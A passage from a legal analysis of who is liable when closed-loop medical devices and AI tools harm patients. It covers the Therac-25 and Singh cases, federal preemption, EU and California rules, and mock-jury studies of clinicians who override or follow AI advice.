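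Evidence of what was practical can come from a competitor's product, the company's own earlier models, or standards such as IEC 60601-1-10. In federal courts, the patient generally can't use a redesign made after the accident to prove a defect, though the court may admit it if the company argues that the change was impossible.

Courts in some states ask whether a product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, so the patient may not have to propose another design. The Restatement also has a separate test for prescription drugs and devices that is much harder for patients to meet. It treats a design as defective only if informed clinicians would not prescribe the product for any class of patients. A controller that helped most patients would not count as defective, even if its stop button was badly designed. Many courts have declined to follow this test, and it makes little sense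 for software because a company can often fix one dangerous feature without losing the treatment's benefits.

### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of them died from the overdoses. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

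In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing to give a patient 180 rads of electron treatment. She typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor up to change it to "e", and started the beam. She had made the correction within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, and part of the software did not register the change. The machine fired a concentrated beam, stopped, and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The screen indicated an underdose, so the operator pressed "P" to proceed, and the machine fired again. Later estimates put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The patient died five months later.

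The operator had good reason to think it was safe to proceed. The machine often stopped for trivial reasons, and the software let her resume with one key up to five times before it required a full reset. The room's video monitor was unplugged and its intercom was broken that day, so she couldn't see or hear the patient. The machine had a stop function, but it gave her so little information that she had no reason to leave the treatment stopped.

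The Therac-20, AECL's predecessor to the Therac-25, is unusually good evidence of a reasonable alternative design. It had independent hardware that prevented the beam from firing in an unsafe configuration. Its software had the same programming error as the Therac-25's, but the error blew fuses instead of injuring patients. AECL removed those hardware protections from the Therac-25 and relied on the software.

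AECL first sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the "up" key from the keyboard and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger. The company eventually added an independent hardware shutdown. The injured patients' lawsuits settled, so no court ruled on how to divide the blame for the best-known software accidents in medicine. The accidents are still a reason to give a closed-loop pump a stop control that acts directly on the hardware, and a message describing what went wrong that the nurse sees before she restarts it.

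### *Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences*

A jury divided the blame in *Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences*, which the Washington Court of Appeals decided in 2009. During Anil Singh's heart surgery in Everett, Washington, in 2004, the surgical team used an Edwards monitor connected to a catheter in his heart. A small heating element in the catheter warmed the blood so that the monitor could measure its flow. A software defect caused the element to overheat and burn his heart, and he needed a transplant.

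Edwards had known about the defect since 1998 and corrected the software in newer monitors, but it did not recall the older ones. The jury awarded $31.75 million in compensation and $8.35 million in punitive damages. It put nearly all of the fault on Edwards and a token share on the hospital. The appeal court upheld the punitive damages under California law, because Edwards had made its decisions there and Washington does not normally allow such awards.

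The monitor did not adjust treatment, but its software controlled a heater inside a patient, so this case is closer to one involving an infusion controller than most software cases are. Jurors don't explain how they divide fault, but it probably mattered that Edwards had known about the bug for six years while the people in the operating room had no way to see it. In the norepinephrine case, the nurse could have known that the bed had moved, so a jury might well give the hospital a larger share of the fault.

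*Singh* is also a warning to companies that correct a problem only in new products. Many states require a company to take reasonable steps to warn users when it learns of a danger after the sale. A developer with remote access to its controllers may find it hard to argue that reaching existing users was impractical.

### Whether software is a product

Strict product liability traditionally applies to physical goods, so a developer may argue that its software is a service or a collection of information. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm used in bail decisions was not a product under New Jersey's product liability statute. Crowell & Moring's *Shifting Liability* (2020) observed that courts had not traditionally treated pure software as a product and had not yet addressed the question for AI in health care.

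The defence that software is not a product is weak for a controller inside a pump, because the pump is plainly a product and the software is part of it. The defence is stronger for a controller that runs on a remote server and sends commands to another company's pump, but courts have become more willing to look at what the software does. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than ideas expressed within it. A claim about how a controller calculates a dose or where its override is located also concerns design. The FDA's classification of software as a medical device helps the patient's argument, but Crowell & Moring note that courts need not adopt that classification.

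Patients can avoid the question by suing for negligence, which doesn't require a product. Michael Taylor's lawyers did so in *Lowe v. Cerner*. Cerner had sold a Virginia hospital the software that physicians used to enter orders. After surgery, Taylor was supposed to have his blood oxygen monitored. According to Kaplan and Pallier, he alleged that the way the software set the start time of orders caused the checks to begin too late. A fall in his oxygen went undetected and he suffered brain damage. (Mello and Guha's description of the case refers to scheduling medication, but the order in dispute on appeal was for monitoring.)

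Taylor settled with the hospital and the physician, then sued Cerner for negligent design and failure to warn. The trial judge ruled for Cerner without a trial, finding that Taylor had not identified an industry standard that the software had to meet and that the company had no notice of the danger. In November 2022, the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed that ruling, holding that a jury could reasonably find that the design fell short of industry standards, that Cerner knew of the problem, and that it failed to warn users. The case had no final judgment by January 2025.

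The court did not find Cerner liable, and order-entry software does not control a treatment. But *Lowe* matters for overrides because the alleged defect was in the interface. The program did what its designers intended, but the physicians believed they had given a different instruction. A nurse could make the same kind of mistake if a button marked "manual" left the old infusion rate running. In a state that relies on industry standards, the requirements of IEC 60601-1-10 could help the patient prove what a careful developer would have done.

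### The learned intermediary defence

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a company that makes a prescription drug or device meets its duty to warn by warning the clinician instead of the patient, because the clinician knows the patient's condition and can weigh the risks. Most American states accept this rule. It is a defence only to claims about warnings, so it does not protect a company from a claim that its device should have had a stop button.

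The developer of the norepinephrine controller would say that it told the hospital's physicians to keep the gauge level with the heart. If the physicians already knew this from their training, the developer could add that a better warning would have made no difference. These are fairly good arguments about the gauge, but they don't help the developer if the manual failed to explain that "stop" would cut off the drug, because physicians could not have known that from general training.

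The patient can also question whether anyone acted as an intermediary. A physician decided to put the patient on automatic control, but nobody chose the dose that caused the stroke. Crowell & Moring warned in 2020 that a company might lose the defence if its AI bypassed the physician's decision, and recommended that a physician review every AI decision. A physician can do that for software that reads a scan, but not for a pump controller that recalculates the dose every few seconds.

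Courts could resolve this by dividing the warnings. The physician seems suited to receive warnings about which patients should use the controller. Warnings about faults during treatment need to reach whoever is watching the pump, and a screen can deliver them better than a manual. This is an inference, since no court appears to have applied the doctrine to a closed-loop device in this way. It has some support in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, where the Washington Supreme Court held that the developer also had to warn the hospital.

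### Federal preemption and the approval route

Federal law can preempt a claim even when the device's design was dangerous and its warning was poor. In 1976, Congress prohibited states from imposing requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones on the safety or effectiveness of a medical device. A jury's verdict that a pump should have had another button can count as a state requirement. Whether the claim is preempted depends largely on how the FDA authorized the pump for sale.

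**Substantial equivalence.** Most devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lora Lohr's pacemaker reached the market this way. It failed when its wire broke, and she needed emergency surgery. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her claims proceed because the FDA had examined whether the pacemaker was equivalent to an older device, not whether it was safe. The Court noted that a 510(k) review took about 20 hours on average, compared with about 1,200 for the more demanding route.

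**Premarket approval** requires the company to give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter with premarket approval that burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his physician inflated it above the pressure limit on its label. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that federal law barred the family's claims over the catheter's design and labelling. It reasoned that the company generally may not change an approved design without the FDA's permission, so a state should not be able to demand a different one.

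Justice Scalia's majority opinion argued that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients the device helped. Justice Ginsburg replied in dissent that Congress passed the 1976 law to protect patients and gave no sign that it meant to take away their remedies. Scalia's concern is valid for closed-loop devices, where an override that saves one patient may interrupt good treatment for many others. But the FDA can weigh only the risks it knows about when it reviews the application, and people on an understaffed ward may use a stop button quite differently than the application assumed.

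A claim survives *Riegel* if it is "parallel", meaning it rests on an existing state-law duty that matches a federal requirement. *Liability and Preemption in the New Regulatory Framework of Data Driven Healthcare* (Sreekumar and Horton) gives as examples changes that the FDA never reviewed and failures to report incidents. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim that the company had failed to tell the FDA about problems with a pain pump. The patient must still rely on a state duty. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected claims that a company had harmed patients by deceiving the FDA, because policing such fraud is the agency's job.

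A patient could not base a parallel claim on the FDA's 2023 guidance for closed-loop devices, because its recommendations aren't binding. If the FDA approved a pump without a display of past doses, the missing display would not by itself breach a federal requirement. The claim would be much stronger if the FDA had approved the pump with that display and the company shipped it without one. Courts disagree about whether the FDA's general quality rules, such as those on design control, are specific enough to support a parallel claim.

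Moderate-risk devices can fall between *Lohr* and *Riegel*. The FDA may set "special controls" for a type of device, such as required tests or labels, and Sreekumar and Horton note that some courts have found these specific enough to preempt a claim. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), for example, the Ninth Circuit held that federal rules on tampon labels barred a claim that the label should have carried a different warning. A developer could make the same argument if a special control specified the wording beside a pump's override.

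The American Hospital Association has told the FDA that more than 96 per cent of AI-enabled devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, according to 24x7, a trade magazine on hospital equipment. That suggests most patients injured by medical AI could sue. Patients injured by closed-loop devices may be less able to, because the FDA often requires premarket approval for those that control a treatment directly. GE's automatic control of anaesthetic gas, Sedasys and the adaptive brain stimulators all needed it. Patients may therefore have the weakest claims when they are injured by the devices that people control least.

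The results can be arbitrary. Two people injured by the same kind of hidden override in their insulin pumps could have different rights because the pumps took different routes to market. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G has premarket approval. Tandem's Control-IQ, which also adjusts insulin automatically, came to market in 2019 through De Novo, the FDA's route for new kinds of device with moderate risk. The FDA assesses safety and effectiveness under that route, so Tandem would have a better preemption argument than Medtronic had in *Lohr*, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on that argument.

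One device may also contain parts with different regulatory histories. Kaplan and Pallier cite *Shuker v. Smith & Nephew* (2018), in which the Third Circuit considered each component of an artificial hip separately. If an approved controller ran a pump that had only 510(k) clearance, federal law might bar a claim about the algorithm but allow one about the pump's failure to stop on command.

Software updates complicate liability further. The FDA can now authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes how a company may alter its AI and how it will test each change. If an update followed the plan and caused an overdose, the developer would argue that the FDA had approved the change. If the update went beyond the plan, the patient could argue that the company had sold an unapproved device. The plan and the version history could therefore decide the case before the court considers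 the patient's injury.

When a patient's claim against the developer is preempted under *Riegel*, the patient can normally still sue the hospital over its own care. The hospital and its staff may then be the only parties left to sue.

### Failure to override as a superseding cause

A developer whose controller overdosed the patient may argue that the stroke happened because nobody stopped the controller. Under the doctrine of superseding cause, a later event can break the chain of causation between a defendant's fault and the injury. If the argument succeeds, the developer owes nothing, even if its design was defective.

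A developer's argument that someone else's later mistake broke the chain of causation should usually fail. A later mistake doesn't break the chain if it is the kind of mistake that made the design dangerous. The FDA's guidance discusses complacency, automation bias and loss of situational awareness, so a developer would struggle to say that it couldn't foresee a nurse trusting the screen. *Lowe* also supports this view, because the Fourth Circuit held that Virginia law did not require Taylor to rule out the hospital's and the physician's conduct as causes of his injury.

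The defence is stronger if someone understood the danger and carried on anyway. Suppose the pump showed "artery 65, cuff 80, check gauge height", and the physician read the message, left the controller running and went home. A court might find that decision extraordinary enough to relieve the developer of liability. More often, a jury would treat the decision as a second cause and divide the fault. California's AB 2575 would have barred this defence for clinical decision support systems, but the governor vetoed the bill, so the ordinary rules remain in place.

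A developer may instead argue that it never owed a duty to make the clinical decision. That argument succeeded for the company behind the heart-screening tool in the Alabama case. It is weaker for a controller, because the developer designed the device to act before a clinician makes any decision.

### California's rule on autonomous AI

Since 1 January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46, enacted by AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Because the section covers users as well as developers, it applies to a hospital that blames its AI controller.

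The rule bars one defence but doesn't create liability, so the patient must still prove a defect or negligence. The statute expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A developer therefore can't argue that it isn't responsible because the AI caused the harm, but it can argue that no reasonable engineer could have foreseen what the AI would do. These arguments may sound very similar when a neural network changes after sale, and courts will have to decide how far to allow the second.

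A fixed PID formula may fall outside section 1714.46, as it might have fallen outside AB 2575. This makes little practical difference, because a developer would have trouble calling a formula autonomous when its own engineer tuned it. A state statute also cannot overcome federal preemption, so a California patient injured by a device with premarket approval still needs a parallel claim.

### The TruDi lawsuits

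The claims closest to these questions concern TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its developer, Acclarent, added machine learning in 2021, when Johnson & Johnson owned the company. Integra LifeSciences bought Acclarent in 2024.

In February 2026, Reuters reported that the FDA had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since the change, compared with eight before it. At least ten people had been injured. Two patients who had strokes after damage to an artery sued in Texas, alleging that TruDi had misled the surgeon about the position of an instrument. One also alleged that Acclarent had accepted an accuracy target of only 80 per cent for some of the new technology. Integra said there was no credible evidence that the AI had caused any injury.

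The rise in reports is a reason to investigate, but it can't prove that machine learning caused the harm. Hospitals may have used the system more often after 2021, and the FDA's reports show only that someone associated an event with a device. The patients would need evidence of where the screen showed the instrument, where it actually was, and what the surgeon would have done with a correct display. Reuters described both cases as pending, and no verdict or ruling on the AI's role appears to have been published since.

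TruDi doesn't move the instruments, so the surgeon could always stop. As with the misplaced gauge, though, being able to stop helps little when the reading is believable but wrong.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European patients will find it easier to hold developers liable for harm from newer devices. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while earlier products remain under the 1985 rules. The cutoff applies to each individual product rather than the model, so a pump sold in 2027 should fall under the new rules even if its design dates from 2024. The directive's definition of a product expressly includes software, whether inside a pump or on a remote server, but free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

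A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the instructions, and how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. The Court of Justice had already set a high standard for implants under the old directive. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), it held that a pacemaker or defibrillator could be defective without proof that the patient's own device was faulty, because it belonged to a group with an abnormally high risk of failure.

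The new directive gives a patient several forms of help with proof.

- A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has presented a plausible claim. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
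- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the patient shows that they are likely.

The developer may rebut each presumption. The last should help claimants most when the case involves a neural network that nobody can fully explain. The second could become important for overrides. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies to medical devices in August 2028, a high-risk device without a safe way to stop it would arguably break a mandatory requirement, and a court would then presume it defective.

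A developer that controls its software through updates remains responsible for it after sale. It cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after sale if its own update, or its failure to supply an update needed for safety, caused the defect. It may still be able to argue that scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to reveal the defect, although countries can restrict that defence.

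Under Article 13, the developer's liability to the patient is not reduced if a defect and a third party's act or omission both caused the injury. A German or French patient could therefore recover the full loss from the developer even if a nurse should have overridden the device. The developer might then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law. This is considerably better for patients than a rule that lets the developer argue that the nurse's failure was a superseding cause.

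Countries must put the directive into effect through national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's Product Liability Act. If a country misses the deadline, a patient generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. National courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the patient might have a claim against the state for the delay.

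### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), which would treat AI systems as products under federal law. People harmed by a defective system could sue its developer over its design, its warnings or a broken express warranty. A company that deployed the system could also be liable in some circumstances, such as when the company had substantially modified the system.

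The bill could affect approved devices more than its sponsors' emphasis on chatbots suggests. The 1976 law displaces state requirements, but the bill would create a federal product claim. A patient whose claim *Riegel* now bars might therefore be able to sue under the new Act. Device companies would surely reply that Congress did not mean to undo decades of preemption without mentioning it, and a court could agree. Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first.

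### Who should watch the device after it is sold

The decision in *Singh* depended on what a company knew after its product was in use. Hospitals and device companies are now arguing before the FDA about who should have to collect that kind of information.

Hospitals and physicians want developers to do it, in line with the comments Vaidya reported on the FDA's discussion paper. The American Hospital Association filed its own recommendations on 19 October (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). ATA Action, a telemedicine group, made a similar call (Pennic, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, 2026). It also wanted companies to be able to use predetermined change control plans, and asked for joint federal and state "sandboxes" for testing.

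The hospitals had given their reasons a year earlier, when the FDA asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The American Hospital Association wrote its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations. MedTech Dive reported that the association wanted monitoring requirements for manufacturers, ranging from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance depending on the risk. The association argued that hospitals can't easily find flaws in opaque models and that small rural hospitals may not have the staff to try. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors rather than surgeons to do the monitoring.

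AdvaMed, which represents device companies, replied in the same round that the FDA's existing quality rules provide "robust mechanisms" for checking designs and monitoring products after sale. It warned that "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" could damage safety and innovation. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* describes similar arguments from other trade groups. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that locked models, which don't change by themselves, might need no special monitoring, while models that update themselves might.

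In October 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA to match its expectations to each device's actual risk, accounting for safeguards such as a qualified human reviewer. It preferred tests of specific tasks to broad claims about an AI's competence, and wanted examples of when "shadow-mode" evaluation is sufficient. In shadow mode, the software produces outputs during real care but nobody acts on them. For an infusion controller, a shadow-mode test would show what dose the software would have chosen, but not how the patient would have responded or whether a nurse would have noticed an error.

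AdvaMed has a fair point that a uniform monitoring rule would waste effort on low-risk software. The distinction between locked and changing models is less convincing for closed-loop devices. The PID controller in the norepinephrine case was locked, and it still overdosed the patient when the bed moved. A developer that compared dose increases with bed movements across 200 hospitals could find that pattern long before a single hospital could. The developer would need the hospitals' data, and each hospital would still have to check its own gauges and training.

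If the FDA made monitoring a binding condition of approval and a developer ignored its logs, a patient might be able to bring a parallel claim that *Riegel* would otherwise prevent. The developer would also find it harder to argue that it didn't know about a defect. When monitoring is voluntary, a company has a reason not to look for dangers, because any it finds can become evidence against it. A binding duty would at least prevent a company from improving its legal position by failing to monitor.

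## When the clinician is liable

The patient can also sue the nurse and the physician personally. An employed nurse seldom pays the damages herself, because the hospital is vicariously liable for her and normally insures her. Many physicians are independent contractors who buy their own malpractice insurance. Either can also suffer professionally. In the United States, anyone who pays a malpractice claim on a named clinician's behalf must report it to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which hospitals check before letting a physician practise there.

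Malpractice is negligence by a professional. According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), American and German patients have to prove much the same things: that the clinician owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. A clinician treating a patient clearly owes a duty, so the parties usually argue about breach and causation.

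Whether there was a breach depends on the standard of care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) explains that American courts traditionally defined this standard by custom, meaning what other physicians normally do, but that some now ask what a reasonable physician would do. So few hospitals use automatic vasopressor control that there is little custom to compare against. Expert witnesses would have to reason from the device's instructions and from how careful nurses give norepinephrine by hand.

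Under either test, the jury should judge the nurse on what she knew or should have known at the time. An override isn't negligent just because the controller turns out to have been right.

### Overriding or not, when the AI is right or wrong

In this table, the AI is right if its dose suited the patient. Each cell shows what an injured patient would have to prove against the clinician.

| | The AI was wrong | The AI was right |
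|---|---|---|
| **The clinician left it running** | A careful clinician would have noticed and stepped in, and this would probably have prevented the injury | Some other mistake caused the injury, since an override would not have helped |
| **The clinician overrode it** | The override came too late or replaced one bad dose with another, and this caused further harm | A careful clinician with the same information would have left it alone, or would have managed the drug better by hand, and the patient would have avoided the injury |

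**Leaving a wrong controller running.** If the nurse lowered the bed and forgot to adjust the gauge, her own training is good evidence of a breach. The claim against her is much weaker if a porter lowered the bed while she was with another patient and nobody told her. Sometimes the physician is the better defendant, because the physician chose the target pressure. If the target was 65 but this patient's brain needed 80, the controller gives the wrong dose even when it holds the pressure at exactly 65.

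Causation can defeat even a claim with a clear breach. American courts normally require the patient to show that the breach more likely than not caused the injury. If r₁ is the risk of a stroke with the breach and r₀ the risk without it, the chance that the breach caused a particular stroke is roughly

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of overdose raised the patient's risk of stroke from 4 to 10 per cent. The chance that the overdose caused the stroke is 60 per cent, which is enough to prove causation. But suppose the nurse could not have known about the overdose until it was half over, and acting then would have cut the risk only to 7 per cent. The chance that her delay caused the stroke is 30 per cent, so the claim against her fails. Some states would still let the patient recover part of the loss because the delay reduced the chance of a better outcome.

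**Overriding a controller that was right.** Suppose the gauge is level and the true pressure is 65, but the nurse checks it with a cuff too small for the patient's arm, which gives a falsely high reading. She switches to manual control and lowers the dose, and the patient's kidneys fail from low blood pressure. The patient's lawyer would say that a careful nurse would have used the right cuff. The lawyer could also accept that taking over was reasonable but fault what she did next, for example if she changed the rate and did not check the pressure again for 40 minutes. The developer's accuracy figures would help the patient's case, though the nurse may still have had good reason to doubt a usually accurate controller that night.

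**Overriding a controller that was wrong** usually helps the patient, but a clinician can do it badly. For example, a nurse might stop a pump that is delivering an overdose, then be called away before she restarts it. She would be liable only for the harm her own mistake added, not for the overdose delivered before she could have known about it.

**Leaving a correctly working controller running** gives a patient very little basis for suing the clinician, because seriously ill people can have strokes even when their blood pressure is right. The patient would need to show a separate mistake, such as an hour's delay in noticing that one arm had gone weak.

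Following the AI's recommendation is not in itself a defence. Law360 reported that guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American physicians, makes medical professionals responsible for the accuracy of their conclusions whatever tool they use. Rejecting the AI's recommendation doesn't end a physician's responsibilities either. The guidance is written for physicians who receive a recommendation and then decide, but an infusion controller acts without waiting for a physician's decision.

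### When nobody could have stepped in

A closed-loop device can harm a patient even when the clinician responds promptly, which rarely happens with software that only gives advice. Suppose a fault cuts off a patient's norepinephrine while the nurse is two rooms away helping someone else. As in the earlier illustration, the patient's blood pressure falls below 65 in under a minute. The nurse comes as soon as she hears the alarm and restarts the drug by hand, but it takes several minutes to work, and by then the patient's heart is damaged.

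The patient should lose a claim that the nurse responded too slowly, because no reasonable nurse could have responded faster. The claim would also fail on causation if even a prompt response would have come too late. Judges in many states also instruct jurors to allow for a sudden emergency that the defendant did not create. The same reasoning protects a nurse who was in the room but could not switch the device out of automatic mode because the menu required a password she had never received.

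The patient's lawyer would therefore look for an earlier mistake, such as the nurse silencing the alarm at midnight or the physician ordering automatic control without a preset rate. The lawyer might also blame the nurse for agreeing to take a third unstable patient. She could answer that she had objected and that the hospital had nobody else, which would shift the claim towards the hospital's staffing. A note of her objection, written at the time, would greatly strengthen that answer.

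The misplaced gauge falls between a fault that is obvious and one that is impossible to catch. The nurse had time and a working control, but nothing on the screen suggested she should use it. Research on complacency suggests that many competent nurses would have missed the gauge, which is a fair argument that missing it was not negligent. A jury may be less forgiving, because jurors learn about the gauge at the start of the trial, whereas she had to find it during a shift.

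### How mock juries judge physicians who use AI

Real verdicts are too rare to show how jurors treat these cases, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. Tobia and colleagues ran an early experiment in March 2020, in which about 2,000 American adults read about a physician choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The physician either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. The researchers excluded people who failed comprehension checks and a few others, which left 1,356 participants.

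Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American adults, 248 German physicians and 1,358 other German adults. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. A higher score means the physician is less likely to be liable.

| AI's advice and the physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians |
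|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

In every column, the physician who rejected ordinary advice from the AI and gave an unusual dose did worst, although legal scholars had worried that physicians would be punished for following unusual advice. The other German adults agreed. Rejecting unusual advice and giving the standard dose did not protect the physician.

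The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. This may be because Americans became less impressed by AI, or because the two experiments recruited people through different companies. Tacconelli and colleagues describe accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as statistically equivalent, but their test allowed a difference of up to half a standard deviation, or about 0.7 points for the German physicians. That is almost as large as the 0.72-point gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice, which they treat as real, so the evidence of equivalence is weak for that group.

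A nurse who switches norepinephrine to manual control is in a better legal position than the physician in the bottom row, because adjusting the drug by hand is still ordinary care. But the same experiments suggest that jurors might hold overriding the machine against her.

The radiology experiments support the same conclusion. In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 American adults judged a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 of them read about a brain bleed and 682 about a cancer. Each participant answered one yes-or-no question, whether the radiologist had met their duty of care, and "no" counted as siding with the patient, according to 2 Minute Medicine.

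The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of each case. In the control version, the radiologist used no AI. In the other four, an AI either flagged the abnormality the radiologist missed or missed it too, with or without information about how often the AI made errors.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9 per cent of participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7 per cent in the lung-cancer case. When the AI had missed it too, the figures were 50.0 and 63.5 per cent, according to AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI. If the five groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 130 people, and chance would not easily produce differences of 23 and 15 points. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study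 finds* (2025) adds that a radiologist may be worse off missing something an AI caught than missing it when no AI was used.

In the brain-bleed case, telling participants how often the AI was wrong greatly reduced the share who sided with the patient, to 48.8 per cent. That was about the same as when the AI had also missed the bleed. A defence lawyer would therefore want the jury to hear how many of an AI's warnings are false alarms.

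In the terms of the earlier table, a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning has overridden an AI that was right, and one who misses what the AI also missed has gone along with an AI that was wrong. The brain-bleed figures put the chance of losing at 73 per cent for the mistaken override and 50 per cent for the mistaken agreement. Suppose that both mistakes would do equal harm. A clinician who cared only about the patient would override whenever the AI was more likely wrong than right. A clinician who cared only about lawsuits would override if

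p × 0.50 > (1 − p) × 0.729

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong. That gives a threshold of about 59 per cent. With the lung-cancer figures it is about 55 per cent. The distortion is modest, but it always favours leaving the AI alone.

Clinicians may be able to reduce this risk by showing that they checked. In March 2026, researchers from Brown, Penn State and Seton Hall published another mock-jury study in *Nature Health* (Penn State Health News, 2026). Its 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed bleeding on a brain scan that an AI had flagged as abnormal. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

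In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Penn State reports that nearly 75 per cent of participants found a breach of duty in the first version and 53 per cent, still a majority, in the second. The error and the patient's injury were the same in both, so the participants were rewarding the extra effort.

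A second reading takes time that hospitals often bought the AI to save, a trade-off that Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* also raises. At the bedside, a nurse could do the closest equivalent quickly, by taking a cuff reading and writing it down before deciding to leave the controller on.

### Why a pump may be different

These experiments are the best available evidence on how jurors might react, but applying them to a treatment device takes some guesswork. A radiologist has to write a report, so ignoring the AI's flag is a decision jurors can see. With a pump, the nurse leaves the controller in charge by doing nothing. Jurors might blame her less for that than for a bad override, or they might blame her more if they think watching the pump was her whole job.

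The radiology participants also knew that the AI had been right. In a real case over an infusion controller, the parties might spend most of the trial disputing whether it was, with experts on both sides and a log that only the vendor can fully explain. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that their participants heard no competing experts. Those experiments measured individual opinions rather than a verdict reached after discussion, and most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them.

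The norepinephrine controller gave no warning, so nobody could accuse the nurse of ignoring one. If the pump had an alarm for a mismatch between the cuff and the arterial line, the case would be much more like the radiology cases. A jury would probably judge a nurse who dismissed the alarm more harshly than one who never had it. The hospital should therefore record how often the alarm is false. If nine in ten alarms came from a loose cuff, a jury ought to know that before judging a nurse who dismissed a real one.

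### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened. She called this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator protects the system, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the command to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Early accounts put much of the blame on them. A nurse would be in the same position if the screen showed "automatic control off" because she had pressed the button, even though the pump had never received the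 command.

As applied to medical devices, the argument runs as follows.

1. A developer builds a system that makes most treatment decisions by itself, and gives the clinician an override.
2. Because the override exists, people regard the clinician as being in control.
3. The clinician often lacks the time, information or practice to use it well.
4. When the patient is injured, people therefore blame the clinician for something that the developer or the hospital was better able to prevent.

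Researchers at Johns Hopkins made a similar argument in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025. They wrote that because people think operators control how a technology is used, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". According to Bettelheim, the researchers noted that people consistently regarded physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

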